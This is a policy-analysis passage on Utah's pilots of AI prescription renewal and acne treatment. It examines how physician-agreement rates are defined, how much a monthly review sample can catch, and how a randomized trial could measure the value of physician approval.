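An earlier Utah pilot shows how much the definition of agreement matters. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. The figure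 rose to 97% when it included cases in which a second physician found the renewal appropriate after the first had disagreed. If Doctronic had Nolla's target of 95%, it would pass only on the second definition. A second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the agreement rate but can't lower it. Both figures also leave out the 28% of cases in which the system didn't recommend renewal, so they don't count patients who should have had their medicine renewed and didn't.

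About three months into that pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted no reports of serious safety incidents. It also noted no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), likewise relaxes certain rules for twelve months and states that it is not an endorsement. A regulator's permission to loosen review therefore doesn't show that the review was unnecessary.

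In the acne pilot's last stage, the monthly sample is useful for monitoring but corrects few mistakes. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 20 were wrong, a physician would expect to see two of the 20 in the sample. The other 18 would go uncorrected unless a side effect or a patient's message led someone to notice them.

Comparing results between stages wouldn't isolate the effect of physician approval either, because the patients, the season and perhaps the software will also have changed. Utah could measure that effect by randomly choosing which second-stage patients need a physician's approval before they get their prescription. It could then compare how quickly patients in each group start treatment and how their skin looks after three months. With 400 patients divided equally, the margin of error on the difference between the groups in the share whose acne improves would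 be about 10 percentage points. A trial of that size could reveal a large benefit or harm from waiting for a physician, but it would provide almost no information about rare reactions, so the state would still depend on case-by-case reports for those.
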